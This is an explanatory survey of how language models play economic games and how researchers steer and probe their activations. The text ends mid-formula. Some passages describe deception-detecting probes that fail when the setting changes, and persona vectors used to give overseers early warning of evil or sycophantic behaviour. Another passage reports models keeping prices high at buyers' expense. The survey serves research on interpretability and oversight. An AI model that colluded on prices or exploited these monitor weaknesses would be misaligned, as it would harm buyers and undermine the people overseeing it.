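# Steering and probing language models to understand their behaviour in economic games

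## Language models as players in economic games

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies now use these models to build agents that shop, negotiate contracts and buy supplies for a person or a firm. An agent must decide how much to concede, how much to share and what price to ask, and its owner can gain or lose money as a result. The owner has usually seen it in only a handful of tests and may not know how it will act in other situations.

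Economic games offer a controlled way to study that question. Each game is a small decision about money with exact rules, and economists have decades of results from human players for comparison. Researchers began testing language models on the same games around 2023. More recently, they have started to measure and alter the computation inside a model while it plays.

### Rules of the games

The selfish prediction for a game is what players would do if each cared only about their own payoff and expected the same of the others.

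In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%, according to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and if the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest amount possible. But people often reject offers below roughly 30% of the pot, as Teo (2026) notes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*.

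In the **trust game**, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. In the benchmark data in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), human investors send about half of what they have and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum.

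In a **public goods game** every member of a group chooses how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, whoever paid in. With N players, an endowment of e each and a multiplier α between 1 and N, a player i who contributes cᵢ earns

(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N.

A player gets back only α/N, which is less than one, for each token they contribute, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with four players, each of whom starts with $20 and receives half of the total contributions. Contributing a dollar therefore costs a player a net 50 cents and brings the group two dollars.

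In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so selfish players both defect. The prediction is the same if they play a known number of rounds. Both defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If the players don't know which round will be the last, fear of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

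In **repeated price competition**, two sellers of similar goods each set a price every round, and most buyers choose the cheaper one. In a single round, selfish sellers undercut each other down to the competitive level, where neither gains by changing its price alone. Over many rounds, they may keep prices higher because a price cut can provoke retaliation. Teo's survey lists an experiment in which language models kept prices higher in this way. Cooperation means something different in this game because the sellers gain at the buyers' expense.

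### Altruism, selfishness, spite, fairness and reciprocity

An altruistic player gives up some of its own payoff to raise another's. A selfish player is indifferent to the other's payoff. A spiteful player gives up some of its own to lower the other's. A single number, the welfare weight, describes all three attitudes. It is positive for altruism, zero for selfishness and negative for spite.

A player who cares about fairness compares the players' shares and will accept a loss to avoid a lopsided split. A reciprocal player responds to how others have treated it, returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm.

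A single choice rarely reveals a player's motive. Rejecting $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game costs the responder one dollar and the proposer nine, and fairness, reciprocity or spite could each lead to it. In the 2018 work on inequity aversion, learning agents had a built-in dislike of having less than others, and some of them destroyed a richer player's rewards with no gain to themselves. An observer who saw only the actions might well have called them spiteful. An investor in the trust game may likewise send money out of generosity or because it expects a good return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) found, across 20 models, that a model's expectations about its partner help predict how it reciprocates.

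### How models play when nobody intervenes

Affonso provides the broadest recent baseline, having tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behave much alike in coordination and competitive games, but their cooperation rates range from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

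The two extremes, Opus and GPT-5 Nano, faced different sets of opponents. Opus and eight other large models met only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the 16 mostly smaller models also played each other. Opus cooperates 92.8% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, so its average depends on which opponents it meets. GPT-5 Nano cooperates only 2.1% of the time even after its partner has cooperated, so the gap between the two models is real, but the exact ratio depends partly on the choice of opponents.

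Cooperation rates also differ between versions of similarly named models. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The rate can also change within a single game. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperates more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, so a forecast based on the first nine rounds would have been wrong about the last. Opus 4.6 still cooperates 56.9% of the time in the last round.

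Several studies have asked whether reasoning makes models more selfish. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without this step, using 100 trials per game. In a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20 times. Contributions fell from 100 to 2 with reasoning for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 99 to 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In groups that mixed GPT-4o and o1, the o1 players earned more than their partners, but groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players. Models without a reasoning step can also defect, as DeepSeek-V3 did in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

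Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, made the game longer and added a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them within the group. One group allowed sanctions, so its members got another 20 tokens and could spend one to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent in that group earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if no one contributes. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same structure.

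| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |

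Llama and o1-mini differed sharply, even when the game's parameters were changed or the prompt was retold as a story. In its written justifications, o1-mini argued for contributing nothing because that maximised its own payoff. The o3-mini rows fit the paper's title less well, and they make "reasoning models free-ride" too simple a summary even of this experiment. In those rows, the average contribution rises with the amount of reasoning, though the high setting is based on one run and the other rows on five.

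It fits later models even less well. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that their cooperation depended most on the partner's strategy. They always cooperated in the harmony game, where cooperating is also the selfish choice, whereas older models without reasoning did not. A model that follows incentives closely will also free-ride when doing so earns a higher payoff.

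Llama-3.3-70B matched the human contribution level but rewarded far more than it punished, whereas people in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded. The ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 for people, 0.06 for Llama, and below one for every model. A group's average contribution can therefore match that of people even when its members behave differently.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. Each round, every player in a network chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all its neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each, a defector earned 10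 against a cooperator, and every other result paid nothing. The team ran nine open-weight models on the lattice and kept a version of Meta's Llama 4, because its cooperation curve came closest to the human one.

The Llama 4 agents, the best of the nine models, reproduced the general shape of the human curve, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On the lattice, though, they cooperated less than humans did, averaging 29% against 37%. The mismatch was greater in how much individuals' cooperation rates varied, with a standard deviation of 0.069 for the agents and 0.170 for humans. On the uneven network, the standard deviations were close, at 0.148 for the agents and 0.158 for humans.

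The agents differed most from humans in the rule behind their choices. The researchers plotted how likely a player was to cooperate against the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. When the player had also just cooperated, the lattice agents' curve was about 40 percentage points away from the human curve, and when the player had just defected, it sloped in the opposite direction. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose by coin flip improved several group measures but did not correct the decision rule. The model might be adequate for forecasting average cooperation under the same conditions, but predicting what happens when the incentives change requires the right decision rule.

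### What a generous choice leaves open

Suppose a model gives away $50 of $100 in a dictator game. It may tend to be generous, it may be reproducing reports of dictator games from its training data, or something in the prompt may have suggested an even split. All three explanations fit this result, but they can predict different behaviour in other situations.

In Affonso's data, models that cooperate in about 70% of prisoner's dilemma choices do not demand less than other models when they bargain. This is some evidence against a general disposition, which should show up in more than one game.

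A model's behaviour in a game should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, described each of seven decision problems in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. From some of the wordings they estimated a simple rule that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They then compared this rule with one estimated directly on a new wording. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the two rules that any score on a 0-to-1 scale could show. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for public goods, 0.48 for the ultimatum game, and about 0.53 for the dictator and trust games. A model's generosity under one description of a game is therefore a poor guide to its generosity under another.

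This is a worst-case measure, taken mostly from small models such as GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly steadier on average but less steady in the ultimatum game. The one dedicated reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was among the steadiest, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on lotteries, a number-guessing game and abstract payoff tables. How steady reasoning models are in games about sharing is still unknown.

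Teo argues that a model can retrieve an answer from memory where a person has to work one out, because textbooks and papers contain the solutions to the famous games. This argument is theoretical, and it fits poorly with Teo's own table of earlier findings, where GPT-3.5 cooperates in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, even though the textbook solution is to defect. A broader version of the argument is consistent with this finding, since training text also contains reports of how real people played and a great deal of advice about sharing. Experimenters take the risk of recall seriously. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise, and Li and Shirado did not tell their models that the public goods game would repeat.

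The clearest evidence is that cues in the prompt affect how models play. Models tend to reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless the prompt tells them to maximise their earnings, according to the literature review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that the prompt's language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model.

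*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game where six players with 40 units each must together pay 120 into a pool over ten rounds, or risk losing whatever they have kept. The study varied that risk from zero to certainty. At zero risk, a contribution protects nothing and nobody receives it, yet four of the five models still contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20.0, about an equal share of the target. Replacing loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones changed little, but adding a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered cut the two averages to 0.3 and 1.4. Altruism cannot explain the original payments, because no one gained from them. A model's answers to questions about the game also don't settle how it will play. At positive levels of risk,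 three of the models mostly gave the right answer when asked which strategy paid better, but they contributed the same amount whatever the risk.

### Layers and activations

The rival explanations end in the same printed answer, but they may involve different computations on the way to it, and with open-weight models researchers can record those computations. A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes an adjustment for every token, drawing on the tokens before it, and adds the adjustment to that token's list. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the step as

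h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ and F is that layer's computation. After the last layer the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A 60-token dictator-game prompt therefore produces nearly eight million numbers, even though the answer may be just "50". Single numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers in a list. If one direction separated generous from ungenerous choices across many games and wordings, that would be evidence of a general disposition. If a signal appeared only when the prompt resembled a famous experiment, that would suggest that the model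 was recalling the experiment. An overseer might also be able to read activations for warning signs before the model acts.

Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a layer can contain information about a concept without the model using it for its answer, so reading alone can't show that the model uses the concept. Steering tests this directly. The experimenter adds some amount of the concept's direction to the activations while the model writes, keeps the prompt the same, and checks whether the $50 changes.

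## How a trait direction is found, read and added

Experimenters usually find a direction for altruism by averaging a model's activations over altruistic answers and subtracting the average over selfish answers. They read the trait by comparing a new activation with this difference, and steer the model towards altruism by adding the difference to an activation. Researchers call the difference a mean-difference vector, a steering vector or, for character traits, a persona vector.

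### Origins

The technique started with single pairs of words. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set from the first, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a new prompt. They named this method activation addition. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model produced an insult without steering and a declaration of love with it. In GPT-2-XL, adding a direction made from the word "weddings" at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

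A direction taken from one pair of words also captures any other differences between them, and it doesn't work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged the directions from hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, for example one for agreeing to a change in the model and one for refusing it. The text before the letter was identical, so its contribution cancelled in the subtraction.

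Writing hundreds of pairs for every new trait takes work, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated it with a pipeline that generates the contrasting prompts from a trait's name and a short description. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, in *Steering at the Source* (2026), describe the original setup as five pairs of contrasting instructions and 20 questions, for 200 answers in all. Anthropic's researchers worked mainly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reading for a trait rose before the model began an answer that showed the trait, so it might serve as an early warning. The researchers also used the directions to pick out training data likely to instil a trait. They also tried adding the unwanted direction during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait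 itself.

### Building a direction for altruism

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied this recipe to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

1. They describe the trait. Altruistic responses emphasise benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker, without expecting anything back.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering. Sun and Zhang put each of five altruistic and five selfish instructions in front of every dilemma, which gives 500 prompts.
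3. The model answers, and GPT-4.1-mini rates each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. A pair stays in the data only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the selfish one scores below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored its instruction.
4. They run the remaining answers through Qwen again, record the activations at every layer, and average them over all the tokens of each answer.
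5. At each layer, they subtract the selfish activations from the altruistic ones and average the differences.

If n pairs survive the filter, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the averaged activations of the altruistic and selfish answers in pair i, the trait direction at a given layer is

v = (1/n) × Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ).

The trait direction v is the mean altruistic activation minus the mean selfish one. Suppose activations at a layer had only three numbers, with an altruistic mean of (2, 1, 0) and a selfish mean of (0, 1, 1). Then v = (2, 0, −1). The second entry of v is 0 because the second number in the activations has the same mean in both groups. That number might reflect something the groups share, such as the topic of the dilemmas or the use of English in all the answers.

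Subtraction removes only what the two groups share. If altruistic answers tend to be longer or more emotional, the direction also captures those differences. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that a few components dominate activations averaged over a whole answer, and that the largest tracks the answer's length.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took more precautions and worked with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged activations only from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They then recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions along which these varied, and removed those directions from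 the emotion vectors.

The experimenter also has to choose which answers and which tokens to use. Sun and Zhang filter answers only for the trait, while *Persona Matters* (2026) and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also drop answers with low coherence scores. Some researchers use the activation at a single token instead of an average, either the last token of the answer or the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write.

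### Reading the trait

The simplest reading of an activation a is its dot product with v, which comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

s = a · v.

For the activation (1, 0, 1), the score is 1×2 + 0×0 + 1×(−1) = 1. The altruistic mean scores 4 and the selfish mean −1, so the midpoint is 1.5, and the activation falls slightly on the selfish side even though its score is positive. Sun and Zhang use this raw dot product, so the sign of a score in their data doesn't show which group an answer resembles more.

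Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use a scaled version that avoids the problem. With m as the midpoint between the two means,

κ = 2 (a − m) · v / (v · v).

The altruistic mean now scores 1, the selfish mean −1 and the example activation −0.2.

The same scale helps to choose a layer. The pipeline yields a direction for every layer, and the experimenter usually finds the best layer by trying them all. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 runs for every behaviour in every model. They then tested a shortcut called d′, the gap between the two groups' average κ scores divided by the typical spread within a group. The gap is always 2, so a spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. A high value means the two groups barely overlap, and computing it requires no steering.

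The shortcut worked well for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The behaviours included sycophancy and survival instinct but not altruism. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best improvement in the full search, and trying the top three layers gave 97%. When the models wrote free text, trying the top three layers gave 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the direction came from.

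Readings of individual answers were less useful. On multiple-choice questions with a high d′, an answer's κ score predicted whether steering would succeed on that question. In free text, κ did not predict success consistently across behaviours and models. The free-text result is the relevant one for an experimenter who wants to read a negotiating agent's messages.

### Adding the direction

To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

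a′ = a + βv,

where β is the steering coefficient, and lets the later layers continue from there. With β = 0.5, the example activation becomes (1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, −0.5) = (2, 0, 0.5). Its dot product with v rises from 1 to 3.5, and its κ score from −0.2 to 0.8. A negative β would lower both.

Adding βv always increases the reading (the dot product) by β(v · v), even if v is a random list of numbers, so only a change in what the model writes or chooses counts as evidence. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore includes random vectors of the same length as a control. If adding a random vector changes the model's giving as much as adding the altruism direction does, the effect is not specific to altruism.

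The experimenter must also choose where in the text to add the direction. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the user's prompt, while Izawa and colleagues added it at every token of the answer. These positions need not match the ones the direction came from.

Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare, because a direction vector that is twice as long needs half the coefficient to produce the same change. Sofroniew and colleagues solve this by stating the strength relative to the average length of an activation at the layer where the vector is added. In one of their experiments the strength was 0.5, so the added vector was half that average length.

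Large coefficients degrade the generated text. Sun and Zhang tried values from −5 to 5. Near the extremes, Qwen's stated reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so most of their analysis uses values between −3 and 3. In Gemma-2 2B, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the steering effect levels off as the strength grows, while repetition gets much worse. The paper suggests this happens because strong steering moves activations away from the natural values that later layers can turn into fluent text. The results also depend on which layer is steered. In Llama-3.3-70B, one method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) worked best at layer 29 but severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30 at high coefficients.

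Standard benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along six traits and had GPT-4.1-mini score the coherence of the answers. Coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Yet for five of the six traits, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Other studies did find that steering reduced models' abilities. Anthropic's researchers found that MMLU scores fell when they steered a model against traits it had picked up in training. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the least coherent answers were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent ones.

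The difference may arise because an MMLU question needs only a single letter, while damage can build up over a longer answer. A dictator game also needs only a single number, so an answer such as "50" is weak evidence that a strongly steered model still understands the game. Experimenters can reduce the damage by steering a smaller part of the model. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) where steering changed the trait with much less loss of coherence.

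### Linear probes and AUROC

A mean-difference vector takes no account of how much each number varies within a group. A probe can give less weight to the noisy ones. Its input is a set of activations with labels, such as 1 for altruistic and 0 for selfish. The most common kind, logistic regression, finds a list of weights u and a constant c such that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · a + c)))

is close to 1 for activations with the first label and close to 0 for the others. For a new activation, p is the estimated probability that it belongs to the altruistic group. In *Confidently Deceptive*, a logistic probe scored slightly higher than a mean-difference vector on the same detection task. The weights also form a direction that an experimenter could add to activations, though the best direction for reading isn't always the best for steering.

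Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model simple factual statements as if it had written them, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They averaged the layer-20 activations over all but the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They then rescaled each activation dimension to the same mean and spread, and trained the probe to predict which instruction the model had received.

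AUROC measures how well such a probe ranks cases. Suppose three altruistic answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two selfish answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The altruistic answer scores higher in five of the six possible altruistic-selfish pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank cases the wrong way round.

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold an overseer sets or on how rare the trait is, but both matter in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions are spiteful, and a good probe catches nine of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The overseer then gets 99 false alarms and nine real ones.

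Probes often fail when the setting changes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and token positions. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.3-70B. With the standard instructions, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.69. On one set, where prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697, but the researchers chose those instructions after seeing the test results.

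On nine of the ten sets, probes trained on examples from the same set scored at least 0.993. The activations in those sets therefore separated honest from deceptive answers, but the standard probe had learned a distinction that didn't carry over to them. A probe for altruism trained on moral dilemmas could fail in bargaining for the same reason.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Mean differences and probes both require someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate directions without any labels. It is a separate network that expands an activation a into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

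z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ keeps the entries of z from going negative, and the W and b terms are learned in training. In the version described in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching part of W_dec gives that feature's direction.

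*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes without known labels. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely. One SAE for Gemma-2B has 16,384 features to interpret at a single layer.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* selects features by comparing the model's activations on pairs of prompts. The first pair consists of two dictator-game prompts that differ only in whether they use the word "generous" or "selfish", and δ is the difference between their activations at the final token. A feature's score is the dot product of δ with the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If δ were (2, 0, −1), a feature pointing along (1, 0, 0) would score 2 and one along (0, 1, 0) would score zero. The study repeated this with eight more pairs that use other sums of money,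 synonyms and task wordings. To be eligible, a feature must rank among the 1,000 strongest in its layer for all nine pairs, and its score must always have the same sign. The study kept the top 2,048 eligible features, 0.024% of all features across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025) selects features by their effect on play. A prompt for the repeated prisoner's dilemma activated 2,339 of the Gemma-2B features on at least one token. Chojnacki steered with each of these features in both directions, across all 64 possible histories of three rounds, and recorded how the probability of defecting changed.

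Chojnacki amplifies a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, as with a mean-difference vector. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* combines many features into one vector per layer. It multiplies each feature's direction by how much more active the feature is under the generous prompt than under the selfish one, and adds up the results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead increase the feature's entry in z and replace the original activation with the rebuilt one, so any part of the original that the SAE fails to rebuild is lost.

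Arad and colleagues found that features which respond to a word in the input are rarely the ones that bring related words into the output, so choosing features for steering by what activates them is a common mistake. One feature in Gemma-2 was highly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Another feature promoted the word "hair". When it was amplified moderately, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it repeated "hair".

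One way to find features that affect the output is to amplify each one on a neutral prompt and check whether its associated words become more likely. On a steering benchmark with Gemma-2-9B-IT, keeping only the features that passed this test raised the score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546, still below the 1.075 achieved by simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found an even larger gap between association and effect. When it selected features by the size of a coefficient measuring their association with the model's answers, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effects of steering. In 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, the effect was in the opposite direction to the coefficient.

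A feature can also have a large effect just because it represents the label of an answer. Chojnacki's prompt used "green" for cooperating and "blue" for defecting, and steering with features for these two colours strongly changed the model's choice. Chojnacki included these features as a sanity check, but with less obvious labels, such a feature could be mistaken for a cooperative trait. Steering with an unrelated feature could also make the model answer with neither colour, even at low strength, so Chojnacki used only strengths at which the probabilities of "green" and "blue" still added up to nearly one.

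### Activation patching

Activation patching uses values that the model produced in another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The researcher picks two similar prompts that lead to different answers, runs the model on the first, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replaces some of the activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer.

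*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses generous and selfish versions of the dictator game as its two prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. If copying some of the generous run's values into the selfish run raised giving to about 36%, the patch would close half the gap. The study patches only the selected SAE features, always at the same layer and token position, both from the generous run into the selfish run and the other way round.

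Copying generous activation values into the selfish run tests whether they are sufficient to produce generous giving, while copying selfish values into the generous run tests whether the original values were necessary for it. If generous giving requires two components, patching either one alone into the selfish run does nothing. If either component is enough, disrupting one in the generous run changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither matters. Models do contain such backup components, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

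Patching can find only the parts of the model that deal with the difference between the two prompts. With the generous and selfish pair, it won't detect components that process the amount of money or recognise the game, since these do the same thing in both runs. It may also find components the model uses to follow an instruction to be generous, which may not be the ones that make it give when the prompt assigns no character. Altruism directions built from contrasting instructions share this weakness, so it is important to test both under a neutral prompt.

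The researcher must also choose which components to swap, how to create the contrasting run and how to measure the change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the type of contrasting run and the measure can change which parts of a model seem to matter. Some researchers skip the second prompt and set activations to zero, but *reward-lens* (2026) warns that zeros can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. A change in how much the model gives might then reflect general disruption rather than the loss of anything related to altruism.

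## What altruism and spite predict in bargaining, public goods and pricing

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards altruism and it still contributes nothing to a public good. The steering may have failed, or it may have made the model more altruistic but not enough to contribute in that game. To tell which, the researcher needs to know what a player with a given degree of altruism would do.

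### The welfare weight

In the simplest model, a player values its own payoff plus a fixed fraction of everyone else's:

U = own payoff + w × (sum of the other players' payoffs).

The number w is the welfare weight. A player with w = 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to bring someone else a dollar, and one with w = −0.25 would pay up to 25 cents to make someone else lose a dollar. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) used a version of this formula to explain how people play, and kept w between −1 and 1 so that nobody cares more about others than about themselves. Calculations below without a citation are original applications of the formula, and they assume a one-round game until the discussion of repeated pricing.

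Take a public goods game with four players, in which each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to everyone. Contributing one token costs a player 0.6 after its own return and brings the other three players 1.2 in total. U therefore changes by 1.2w − 0.6, and the player contributes only if w is above 0.5. With n players and a return of γ per token, the condition is

w > (1 − γ) / ((n − 1)γ),

which matches Levine's result for players whose weight doesn't depend on their opponents. At a return of 0.5, the threshold for four players falls to one third.

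Players with w = −0.9, 0 and 0.45 all contribute nothing in the first game, so contributions cannot distinguish spite from selfishness or mild altruism. Steering that raised w from 0 to 0.45 would seem to have no effect, while raising it further to 0.55 would make the player contribute everything.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for each of the other games.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
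| Give money away as a dictator | w > 1 |
| Return money as a trustee | w > 1 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0) with a partner who cooperates | w > 2/3 |
| Contribute to the public good (four players, return of 0.4) | w > 1/2 |
| Invest in the trust game, expecting nothing back | w > 1/3 |
| Cooperate in the same prisoner's dilemma with a partner who defects | w > 1/4 |
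| Reject 20 out of 100 in the ultimatum game | w < −1/4 |

A player with w = 0.7 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does. But as a proposer in the ultimatum game, it asks for as much as it thinks the responder will accept, because it values its own dollar more than the other player's. So Affonso's finding that cooperative models don't demand less when they bargain is weaker evidence against a general disposition than it seems.

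In the two prisoner's dilemma rows, a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4, while a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the partner gains 3. A player with w = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Claude Opus 4.6 does the reverse in Affonso's repeated games, a pattern that a fixed weight applied round by round can't produce.

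### Partial giving in the dictator game

A dictator who gives away g out of 100 has U = 100 − g + wg, or 100 − (1 − w)g. This is a straight line in g, so the best gift is nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1. In experiments, people often give an amount in between. In one experiment cited in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), about 60% of people gave something but less than half of the money. Levine concedes that the linear theory doesn't explain such gifts.

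One remedy is to let each extra dollar matter less the more a player already has. If U is the square root of the player's own payoff plus w times the square root of the other's, the best gift for a positive w is

g = 100w² / (1 + w²),

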